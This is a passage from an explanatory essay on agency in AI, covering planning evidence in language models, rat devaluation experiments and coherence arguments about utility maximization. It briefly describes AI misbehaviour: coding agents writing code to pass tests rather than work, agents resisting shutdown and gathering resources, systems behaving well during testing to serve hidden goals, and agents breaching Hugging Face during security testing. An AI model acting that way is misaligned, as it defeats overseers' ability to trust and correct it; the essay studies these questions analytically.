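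Planning one word ahead passes this test fairly clearly. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model has to write "an" first. Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen 3 models on such sentences. The smallest always wrote "a", while the version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) got "an" right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers switched off features for the planned word, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was right. When they amplified those features in sentences a model had got wrong, it became more likely to choose the right article.

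Whether models plan rhyming couplets is more contentious. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. The researchers altered each model's activity at the end of the first line to push it toward a different rhyme. One model ended a line about soaring with "where true joy will sing" before the change and "bathed in a golden light" after it. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. It produced the new rhyme about as often as it had produced the original rhyme in the unaltered couplets, so the earlier words of the second line led toward the new rhyme.

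Hanna and Ameisen found little such preparation in Qwen 3. They pushed the models toward a new rhyme, but the models were no better at completing the resulting lines with that rhyme than at completing normally written lines with it. Most of the time, the models seemed to write the second line with little planning and retrieve the sound they had to match from the first line only after detecting that the second was nearly over.

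However, Hanna and Ameisen's intervention was weaker. Even the larger models switched to the new rhyme only about 40% of the time, so the test may have missed some planning. Both studies also had results compatible with models that plan the last few words of a line but not the whole line. In the model Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the planned rhyme mattered mostly toward the end of the line, and Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features that prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

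The strength of the evidence for planning also depends on where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by altering its activity at the last word of the first line, but this is much like replacing that word with a different one. A model that looks back for the rhyme only when it needs the rhyming word would respond in the same way. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has worked something out before starting the second line, and they found a pronounced one only in two Gemma models from Google, with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

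In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined activity at the line break of a couplet in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme there. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model but had almost no effect in any other model, including one more than twice as large. Those models held the information at the line break but got the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was large.

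Training may explain why language models plan inconsistently. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still continues from the correct "an", so its failure to plan causes an error on only one word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models face more pressure to plan when they have to continue from the results of their own choices, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning. The Sokoban agent learned under that kind of pressure, since a box it pushed into a corner stayed there. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning on language models than they did on the ones in these studies, so rhyming couplets from small or older models may be weak evidence of how far ahead the strongest current models plan.

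## Tests that tell the four properties apart

Researchers can rarely look inside a system as closely as Bush and colleagues looked inside their Sokoban agent. Animal psychologists had the same difficulty with rats, and around 1980 they developed a test that relies on behaviour alone. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects food and wants it, or out of habit, because earlier rewards linked the sight of the lever to pressing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as the food stays pleasant.

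### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between the explanations by making food unpleasant to rats. The rats earned one food by pressing a lever and got a second food free, whether or not they pressed. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group acquired an aversion to the free food. (In experiments of this kind, an injection of lithium chloride makes the rats ill after eating.) When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for it, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Both groups had acquired a similarly strong aversion, so the difference must have come from which food they were averse to.

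The last step works only if no food arrives, because a rat that gets the spoiled food can learn to stop pressing even without forecasting. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of how brains and machines predict the future, describes goal-directed control as "model-based", meaning the animal works out what pressing leads to and what that is worth now. Habit is "model-free", meaning the animal stores a value for pressing itself.

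Suppose the stored value of pressing is 1, not pressing is worth 0, and the spoiled food is worth −1. Each press moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward the value of the outcome. A model-based rat stops at once because it forecasts −1. A model-free rat keeps pressing, but if the spoiled food arrives each time, its stored value drops below 0 after seven presses and it stops too, so an experimenter could mistake it for an animal that forecasts. If no food arrives, the stored value falls toward 0 at the same rate whether or not the food was spoiled, so any difference between rats whose food was spoiled and rats whose food was not must come from something other than the stored value.

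The rats in the 1981 experiments had each earned about 100 rewards. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes an experiment published in 1982 in which Adams trained some rats until they had earned 100 rewards and others until they had earned 500. Half of each group then acquired an aversion to the food.

| Training | Pressing without food, compared with controls | Pressing once food returned, compared with controls |
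|---|---|---|
| 100 rewards | Lower | Lower |
| 500 rewards | About the same | Lower |

The overtrained rats had learned that the food was bad, since they pressed less as soon as pressing produced it again. But until then they kept pressing, even though they no longer wanted the food. Anyone who had watched only the training would have said that both groups were working for food.

Repetition only partly explains why rats become insensitive to the food's value. In a further experiment by Adams, rats pressed about as often as the 500-reward group but earned only 100 rewards. They were still sensitive to the food's value if their training took two days, but not if it was spread over ten. Dickinson proposed in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. An experiment with two reward schedules fits this proposal.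 Rats stayed sensitive when their rewards depended on the number of presses. They became insensitive after little training when they could earn a reward only after some time had passed, a schedule on which extra presses bring hardly any extra food.

The effect of overtraining is less reliable than textbook summaries suggest. Nelson cites experiments in which rats with several actions and several rewards to choose from stayed sensitive to the rewards' current value despite long training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally in people. There is much stronger support for the basic result that some pressing depends on the current value of the food and some doesn't.

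A second test changes what the action causes without changing the value of the food. Rats learned to press two levers for pellets, with one group earning 120 pellets on each lever and another earning 360. The experimenters then also gave them sugar solution at random intervals, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while the rats with more training kept pressing both levers equally.

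### What a failed test leaves open

A single lever press can be partly under goal-directed control and partly under habitual control. After devaluation, rats typically press less but don't stop. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, takes this as a reason to describe processes, rather than actions, as habitual.

A rat that fails the test may still be able to forecast. When researchers inactivated the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, overtrained rats became sensitive to the food's value again. Apparently they still knew what the lever did, even though they had been pressing it out of habit.

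A rat can also fail because it doesn't yet know that the outcome has changed. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to do two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half of the rats became ill straight after a sugar session, and the other half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had become ill straight away did the second action less than the others but did the first just as much. In a follow-up experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness also did the first action less. Testing only the first action, before the rats had tasted the sugar again, would have wrongly suggested that the sugar's value had no influence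 on it.

### Tests for machines

The same method works for machines. A tester changes something that should matter only if the system has the property in question, then compares the result with that of an equally disruptive change that shouldn't matter. Changing the value of the outcome, blocking the usual route, moving the goal and offering a better means all test how a system responds to its situation. They only partly test for planning, and they don't measure optimization power, which requires comparing what happens with and without the system.

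| Test | What a pass supports | What can pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the outcome worthless | Consequentialist cognition | A system with a stored rule for exactly this change |
| Block the usual route | Goal-directedness | Nothing, but water flowing around a rock passes too, without any forecast |
| Move the goal | Goal-directedness toward the goal itself, not a familiar place | Nothing, but a heat-seeking missile passes too, without any plan |
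| Offer a new and better means | Consequentialist cognition, if the system adopts it before any reward | A system that tries anything new |
| Change a late step and watch the first one | Agentic planning | A system that looks up a memorized plan |
| Remove the system and compare outcomes | Optimization power, by a stated ranking | A lucky system, if there is only one trial |

The value of the outcome can easily be changed for a chess program by reversing the scores it gives to positions. From its next move, the program tries to lose, without any retraining. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a version of this test for a simulated learner, which gets a reward of +1 for pressing a lever and then entering a food magazine. After moderate or extensive training, the reward changes to −1.

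The experimenter could let a coding agent discover halfway through the week that the company has cancelled the product it is building. A control agent would discover that a different product had been cancelled, just as the control rats lost their appetite for a different food. If only the first agent stops or asks what to do, its work depended on what the software was for.

Language models raise a problem that rats don't, because the models' training text describes such situations. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, ask when a model's response reflects a process it shares with people and when it is extrapolated from the training text. An agent might stop because people in stories about cancelled projects stop. Schulz and Scheuber suggest having models from other developers predict the result beforehand. If the predictions are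 correct, the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. They applied this test to a published study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers after reading about trauma and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Three outside models predicted the direction and size of both changes.

A correct prediction doesn't show that the model lacks the process, since a model with the process would respond the same way. But the prediction is a reason to prefer tests in which the agent learns of a change through the results of its own actions rather than from a description. For example, the coding agent might find that the service its software depends on no longer responds.

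Arghal and colleagues moved the goal in their grid mazes by swapping it with the start, and also rotated and mirrored the mazes. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as always heading for the same corner. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). These results suggest that the model moved toward the goal wherever it was, but that the useless key influenced its choice of path.

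Overtraining so far has no close counterpart in language models. The nearest result in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) is that the longer agents had worked on an instrumental goal, the further their stated goals at the end deviated from the goal in their instructions. This resembles a habit, but the experiment didn't make the earlier goal's outcome worthless, so the deviation could also be a change in what the agents were pursuing.

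A machine may fail any of these tests because the task is too hard for it. It may also pass for a wrong reason that is not a worry with rats. As Arghal and colleagues note, a system with other goals might behave as its testers hope because doing so serves those goals.

Even in animals, behavioural tests sometimes can't be used to distinguish between two explanations. Animals that receive shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks that they could escape. For decades, psychologists thought the animals had learned that nothing they did made a difference. But passivity might instead be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals learn to suppress when they have control. Schulz and Scheuber point out that both explanations fitted every shock experiment. Researchers separated them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were able to end their shocks.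 A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second explanation predicted. The equivalent test for machines is to alter a system's internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's routes.

### The seven systems compared

The table below applies the definitions to the seven test systems. "Contested" means that the answer depends on which definition is chosen or on evidence that nobody has for that system.

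| System | Goal-directedness | Optimization power | Consequentialist cognition | Agentic planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Contested: the goal predicts what it does, but so does a one-line rule | Yes: the room stays near the set temperature | No | No |
| Forest fire | Contested: it usually reaches the same end, but a river stops it | Contested: depends on how likely the forest was to burn anyway | No | No |
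| Natural selection | Contested: "more copies" predicts many traits, but not those that outlive their use | Yes: spiders would be wildly improbable without it | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, on the board | Yes, for the results of games | Yes | Contested: Carlsmith's definition includes it, but it may keep no plan between moves |
| House-tidying machine | Contested: yes in its usual house, perhaps not after someone moves the sofa | Yes, in its usual house | No: it has only reflexes | Contested: it would have to cope with changes as a planner would |
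| Language model asked for a plan | Contested: the text serves profit, but the model stops when the text ends | Contested: high for texts, zero for profits if nobody acts | Contested: it may weigh results or imitate how plans read | Contested: it may plan its sentences, but doesn't carry out the business plan |
| Language-model coding agent | Yes, though the goal may be to pass the tests and not to make good software | Yes: working software exists that otherwise wouldn't | Contested: it may forecast a bug or repeat a familiar fix | Probably: a week of dependent steps is hard to improvise |

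The results of an experiment could change some of the contested entries. To find out what the coding agent is pursuing, a developer could include a test that accepts only a wrong answer. An agent whose goal is working software should report the faulty test, while one whose goal is to pass the tests will write code that gives the wrong answer. The experiment would need a control, because an agent might also follow the test because it defers to whoever wrote it. To test the tidying machine, someone could move the sofa and see how the machine responds. No experiment on the fire will settle its optimization power, because that depends on a choice of default.

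Five of the seven have a clear "yes" for optimization power, but only the chess program has one for consequentialist cognition. None of the seven has consequentialist cognition without optimization power, though Levine's delivery drone did when its map was wrong.

### Two other ways to divide agency

Writers who want to avoid a single scale of agency have divided it up differently. Richard Ngo's *Goals and agency* (2020), part of a series on the risks of advanced AI, lists six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

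- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** all of it works toward the plan it judges best.
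- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes five dimensions of agency in *Understanding Artificial Agency*: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy means acting without someone else's prompting and, at higher levels, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has full intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them.

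The goal-directedness dimension has two levels, which closely match the distinction drawn in the rat experiments. The lower level is goal-directedness in Dennett's sense. Bacteria and chess engines qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. The higher level requires the system to choose actions based on both what they lead to and how valuable those outcomes are, as the rats with 100 rewards seem to have done.

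The lists differ because they have different purposes. Ngo wants to know which AI systems would seek influence as a means to other goals, so all six traits concern how a system thinks. An AI isolated from the outside world could have all six. Dung wants to compare all kinds of beings, partly to ask about their moral status, and gives such an AI a low score for efficacy. Chatbots that only produce text also lack efficacy, and ChatGPT lacks autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it. A coding agent that runs its own programs for a week would score higher on both efficacy and autonomy.

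Neither list includes optimization power. Efficacy comes closest, but a chatbot whose advice transforms an industry has no efficacy, despite its large effect on outcomes, because people have to carry out the advice.

The two lists also differ on planning. For Dung, a system has a minimal capacity to plan if it has learned to value some results for what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning systems generally qualify, since they learn to give up an immediate reward for a larger total. Arbital's Pong player would qualify even if it never forecasts anything. Ngo requires the system to consider possible sequences of behaviour, which the Pong player may not do. A chess program with entirely hand-written rules for judging positions does consider many sequences, but it would seem to fail Dung's test because it has learned nothing.

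It is unclear whether "scale" is a property of a system's goal or of the system itself. Ngo gives the example of someone who wants a coffee and could be slightly more certain of getting one by ordering ten. Most people don't do this, even when they can easily afford it, because they think of the goal as getting a coffee in the normal way. On this view, a goal may be defined only within its usual setting, and an AI with such a goal would give up if pursuing it required something extraordinary. One reader preferred to call this a difference in agency. On this reading, an AI that turns a galaxy into computers to prove a theorem may have the same goal as one that just thinks about the proof, but more agency. The two readings are difficult to test because they predict different behaviour only in situations far from anything the system has encountered.

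### Is there such a thing as agency?

Dividing agency into separate properties invites the objection that it is not a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, whereas what counts as a weed depends on what gardeners want. One critic compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit held that once we know all the facts about someone's body and mind, there is no further fact about whether they are the same person over time. Similarly, calling a system an agent may only summarize facts about how it makes decisions and acts on them. The summary works well for people because they resemble one another, but it could mislead us about a machine if only some of those facts are true of it.

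The rat experiments give this some support. The description "the rat is working for food" can cover both goal-directed control and habit, which respond to different changes and depend partly on different parts of the brain. The table of systems also gives it some support, since the entries in its four columns often differ for the same system.

Critics of the objection reply that it sets too high a standard. They argue that a category is natural enough if it is useful in science, and that agency is as useful as many categories in biology. Another reply is that evolution favored sensing, moving creatures that pursue goals, so the relevant properties may tend to occur together even though they can occur separately. Whether they also tend to occur together in AI systems is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how developers train those systems.

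The critic's main concern is that treating agency as a natural kind encourages the idea that there is a perfect agent, usually an expected utility maximizer, and that people and current AI systems are imperfect versions of it. This idea makes it seem obvious that more advanced systems will come closer to the ideal, but the definitions of the four properties don't imply that. A system could become better at planning, or steer outcomes more powerfully, without its preferences fitting a single utility function, so anyone who expects its preferences to converge on one needs a separate argument.

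## Whether coherent preferences imply the pursuit of goals

The best-known argument that a capable AI system's preferences will converge on a single utility function is the coherence argument. It starts from the observation that inconsistent preferences cost an agent things it values, and writers on AI risk have used it to predict that intelligent machines will pursue goals and seek power. It has three steps:

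1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing for them.
2. A highly capable agent won't do that, so it will act like an expected utility maximizer.
3. An expected utility maximizer pursues goals in the dangerous sense, which includes gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

### The money pump

The usual illustration of the first step is a money pump. In a version by Yudkowsky, an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. Suppose it starts with an apple and ten pennies, and meets a trader who has all three fruits.

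| Trade | Agent now holds | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 10 |
| Apple and a penny for a cherry | Cherry | 9 |
| Cherry and a penny for a banana | Banana | 8 |
| Banana and a penny for an apple | Apple | 7 |

The agent liked every trade, but it has paid three pennies to get back the apple it started with. If the trader keeps going, the agent will be out of money after ten trades and holding a cherry.

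No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give apples a higher number than bananas, bananas a higher number than cherries, and cherries a higher number than apples. The number for apples would then have to be higher than itself.

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the exact conditions under which a utility function does fit. An agent's preferences match the maximization of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

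- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same in both gambles (and likewise for other percentages).
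- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B for it, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The fruit agent violates transitivity. People who make the coherence argument usually hold that violating any of the four conditions leads to losses of a similar kind.

### A utility function for every policy

In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that the third step fails, because every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. For any policy π, define

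$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is an action, and $\pi(h)$ is the action the policy takes after $h$. The actual policy gets 1 point at every step, and a policy that ever acts differently misses at least one of those points. The actual policy therefore maximizes $U$, however pointless its behaviour looks.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that just twitches, such as a random number generator connected to some motors. Once the robot has twitched left, left and right, an observer can write a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. If the robot then breaks down, the observer can assign 1 to breaking down at that moment. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply, but this one has no reason to do anything.

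A researcher who had published the construction earlier pointed out a technical problem. Suppose the robot's first twitch, to the left, tips it off a table and destroys it, so that it collects 1 in total. If it had twitched right, it would have got 0 for that step but stayed on the table, and it could have collected 1 at each of the next nine steps. The policy that Shah's construction was supposed to make optimal therefore scores 1 when 9 was possible. Giving 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because twitching right then brings a total of 0. Shah accepted the correction and added that the original version works if nothing can end the sequence of steps.

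The construction is possible because the theorem doesn't restrict what an agent may care about. The fruit agent could enjoy trading in circles, like Byrnes's restaurant customer with her pizzas.

Shah gives another reason to doubt that the theorem could support such a strong conclusion. Advanced AI would presumably be just as dangerous in a world without chance, where it could predict everything exactly. But an agent in that world never faces a gamble, so the theorem requires little more of it than transitivity. It would be very strange if transitivity alone could show that machines will take over.

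Even an intelligent agent with coherent preferences need not pursue goals, because it could know how to bring about many different outcomes and never use that knowledge when it acts. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but this is a fact about the people who build AI, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without such facts. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and objects only to inferring this from the theorem.

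### Which utility functions count

The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing how the robot will twitch. Fernandez (2019) proposes in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that a system is goal-directed if the *best* way to predict it is to treat it as an expected utility maximizer. A short program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that treated the robot as a maximizer would have to model the world, work out what each possible twitch would cause, and compare the results with a very detailed description of the right outcome. This program would be far longer and predict no better. A chess program, by contrast, is easier to predict by asking which moves would help it win.

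The result of this test depends on the observer, like that of the test Orseau and colleagues ran on their triangle, but Fernandez expects the answers to vary little because people have similar abilities.

Shah replied that many people have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another reader objected that, in practice, researchers would have to work out how a powerful AI behaves before they could tell whether a maximizer is the best model of it, and by then they could check directly whether it deceives anyone. Fernandez also expects the test to classify most systems more intelligent than the observer as maximizers. The coherence argument was meant to support that claim, and Fernandez left the case for it to another post.

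Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, thought that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky starts with an agent that already has goals and concludes that expected utility is the right way to describe it mathematically. Kosoy agreed that this conclusion has little content unless someone restricts the class of utility functions, and that the theorem's assumptions aren't good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour.

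Kosoy's own reason for expecting dangerous goals is that a generally intelligent system, which builds a sophisticated model of the world from very little, will learn from that model that resources are useful. Shah offered Google Maps as a planner that doesn't seek resources, and Kosoy answered that Google Maps works only within a model that its makers gave it. This difference is real, but it explains only how a general planner would come to *know* that resources are useful. That knowledge affects what the planner does only if it chooses its actions to bring about outcomes that resources would help it achieve.

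Other readers suggested allowing only utility functions over states of the world, which would exclude the one Shah built for the robot. Shah replied that this restriction requires a reason to think an AI will have preferences about states of the world, and that anyone with such a reason no longer needs the theorem to argue that the AI will be goal-directed.

### Pressure toward coherence

Shah's argument concerns what coherence logically requires. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that people worried about AI want to know what coherence makes *likely*. She adds that an agent can still be worse off because its preferences conflict, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behavior.

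One of Grace's examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes that she can't attend. An observer can always say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually prefers its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is wasting at least $52 a year by its own standards and has a reason to change.

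This reply requires preferences to be more than patterns in behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the car, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars' behaviour is the same for now, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

Grace expects that an agent that removes its inconsistencies will usually keep similar preferences and waste less. Suppose an agent is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. A trader might sell it a red ball for fifteen and buy it back for ten. To fix this, the agent is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a strong desire for some particular sequence of purchases. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world, just as a car covers more distance when the people taking turns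 driving want to go to the same place. So a more coherent agent will on average be more goal-directed.

The pressure need not come from the agent. Its makers may fix inconsistencies that cost them money, and less coherent agents may lose out in competition. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace wrote, sets out what an agent would need in order to reform itself:

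- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely losses are large enough to be worth the trouble.
- It treats the losses as a reason to change.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The third condition may not hold, because the fruit agent could conclude that losing three pennies was good, since the loss consisted of three trades it liked. On the strength of the pressure toward coherence, Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make humans coherent. People still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, which involves a pair of choices between gambles.

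In the discussion under Grace's post, Grace and Shah settled most of their disagreement by dividing the argument into two steps. An agent "weakly" has goals if the outcomes of its actions make some difference to some of its decisions, and "strongly" has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that coherence gives an agent that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them, though neither knew how strong this pressure is. But Shah doubted that being intelligent implies having goals even weakly. Shah's example was a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a store of specialist knowledge, which might have no goals at all.

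Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection, that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. He compared utility to the "health points" of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and someone could prove theorems about them, but that wouldn't show that people have them. Another commenter answered that health points would be very useful if they helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that an engineer trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work, and that utility functions are similarly unhelpful for working out how to design an AI. His objection doesn't affect the gym example, since anyone can see that the assistant wastes money, but it weakens the claim that the assistant's reform would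 lead to one particular mathematical endpoint.

### Preferences with gaps

The first step of the coherence argument also has problems. In February 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI risk supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses or exploitation, and several others concern only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that lose for no gain, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

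Thornley thinks capable agents could do without completeness. A woman choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album might not prefer either. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, she is not indifferent but has a gap in her preferences. No utility function can represent that gap, because it would give each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

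Preferential gaps can also expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose the woman trades the egg for the album, and then someone offers her the egg minus a dollar for the album. Her preferences allow both trades, but if she accepts the second, she has lost a dollar for nothing. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having turned down the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley shows that if an agent has transitive strict preferences and knows in advance which trades it will meet, this rule protects it from every money pump of this type without making it act against a preference.

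Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments, objected that the woman has no reason to follow the rule, because the original egg is no longer available when the second offer comes and so shouldn't affect her choice. Thornley replied that this objection concerns what is rational, while the coherence argument is a prediction about advanced AI. That prediction is undermined if such systems even might follow the rule.

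Another commenter noticed that the rule fills in gaps in an agent's preferences as the agent makes choices. After giving up the egg, the woman acts as if she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley conceded that an agent following the rule would act like a full maximizer once it had turned down a wide enough range of options, but thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

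Critics called completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for an example of a powerful and useful system that would violate it. One answer was that comparing options takes effort. If settling every comparison would take an agent a hundred times as much thought, it may do better to leave some of them open. If it settles them carelessly, it may end up with circular preferences like those that ruined the fruit agent.

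The original money pump argument still holds despite these objections. In reply to Thornley, Shah proved that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that lacking cyclic preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The difference may not matter much for whether an agent is dangerous, because someone who can't rank the egg against the album can still want both, and money would help her get both.

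### What training adds

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in the second half of 2026, in a comment under Shah's post. He referred to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the breach on 20 July in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*.

In the comment, Yudkowsky argues that Shah's objection misses how the argument works in practice. Almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will give low grades to strategies that run around in circles, and natural selection works against the same behavior in animals. An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would remove it. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites the Hugging Face breach, which AI agents carried out during security testing, according to an OpenAI report described in Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals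 How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026). He argues that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do that.

Byrnes replied that the argument has two parts and that Shah's point was only that it needs both. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, for a reason that has to be specified. The second is that a highly competent agent of this kind will seek power and resources. Byrnes considers Yudkowsky's remark about training one valid reason, especially since developers already train language models with rewards for checkable results, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Competition between AIs or careless developers could also be the reason.

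This division also clarifies what later theorems can contribute. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) is about an agent's values over the final state of a world without chance. Because it starts with an agent that cares how things end up, it belongs to Byrnes's second part.

Byrnes expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes by default, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. They disagree about whether this can be assumed without argument. Since no theorem guarantees it, Byrnes thinks it may be possible to build AI that also cares about other things, as with the mixed preferences in the paperclip example.

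To show that the premise matters, Byrnes imagines a classroom stock market whose students don't care how much pretend money they end up with. They want the prices to match funny numbers, such as 666. Others could easily profit from their trades, but no coherence theorem would give the students a reason to stop. One commenter answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade coherently. That is true of a market, because traders who lose their money can no longer influence prices. Training has a similar effect when low scores make a behavior less common. In both cases, the selection pressure comes from the scoring and affects only what is scored.

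So Yudkowsky's reply supports the conclusion for many systems by adding a premise about how developers train them. The premise is well supported for agents that developers reward for results on long tasks, but much less well supported for a model that has only learned to predict text. Even where the premise holds, it doesn't establish everything the third step requires. A system can earn high grades by repeating what worked before, as Arbital's Pong player may, without forecasting or wanting anything. If the grades depend on whether a program passes its tests on Friday, they don't by themselves favour agents that care what happens to the program in ten years.

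Whether other preferences survive training depends on how much they lower the agent's score. Suppose a coding agent refuses to read its colleagues' private messages. If the messages never help with the graded jobs, training on results puts no pressure on the agent to stop refusing. If reading them would raise its chance of passing the tests from 75% to 80%, training will favour versions of the agent that read them, unless the developers also penalise this.

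## How well language models plan

Training that grades language models on their results has probably helped make them much better planners. Planning competence is how well a system can find and carry out sequences of actions that reach a stated goal. It is fairly easy to measure, because a program can check whether a plan works regardless of how the system produced it.

### Checking a plan

Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A problem consists of a start state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a planner can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time:

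| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |

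Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that tackles the two halves of the goal separately gets into trouble whichever half it starts with. It can put B on C straight away, but then A is at the bottom of a stack of three. If it frees A and puts it on B first, it can't pick up B. The shortest plan that works has six steps:

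1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A checking program goes through the plan from the start state, testing each action's preconditions and updating the state, then compares the final state with the goal. If a plan began "pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A", the checker would reject it at the third step because C is still on A. It would accept a plan that first picked up B and needlessly put it down again, since most such tests count any valid plan as a success.

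Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a program can try everything. Ten blocks can stand in about 59 million.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

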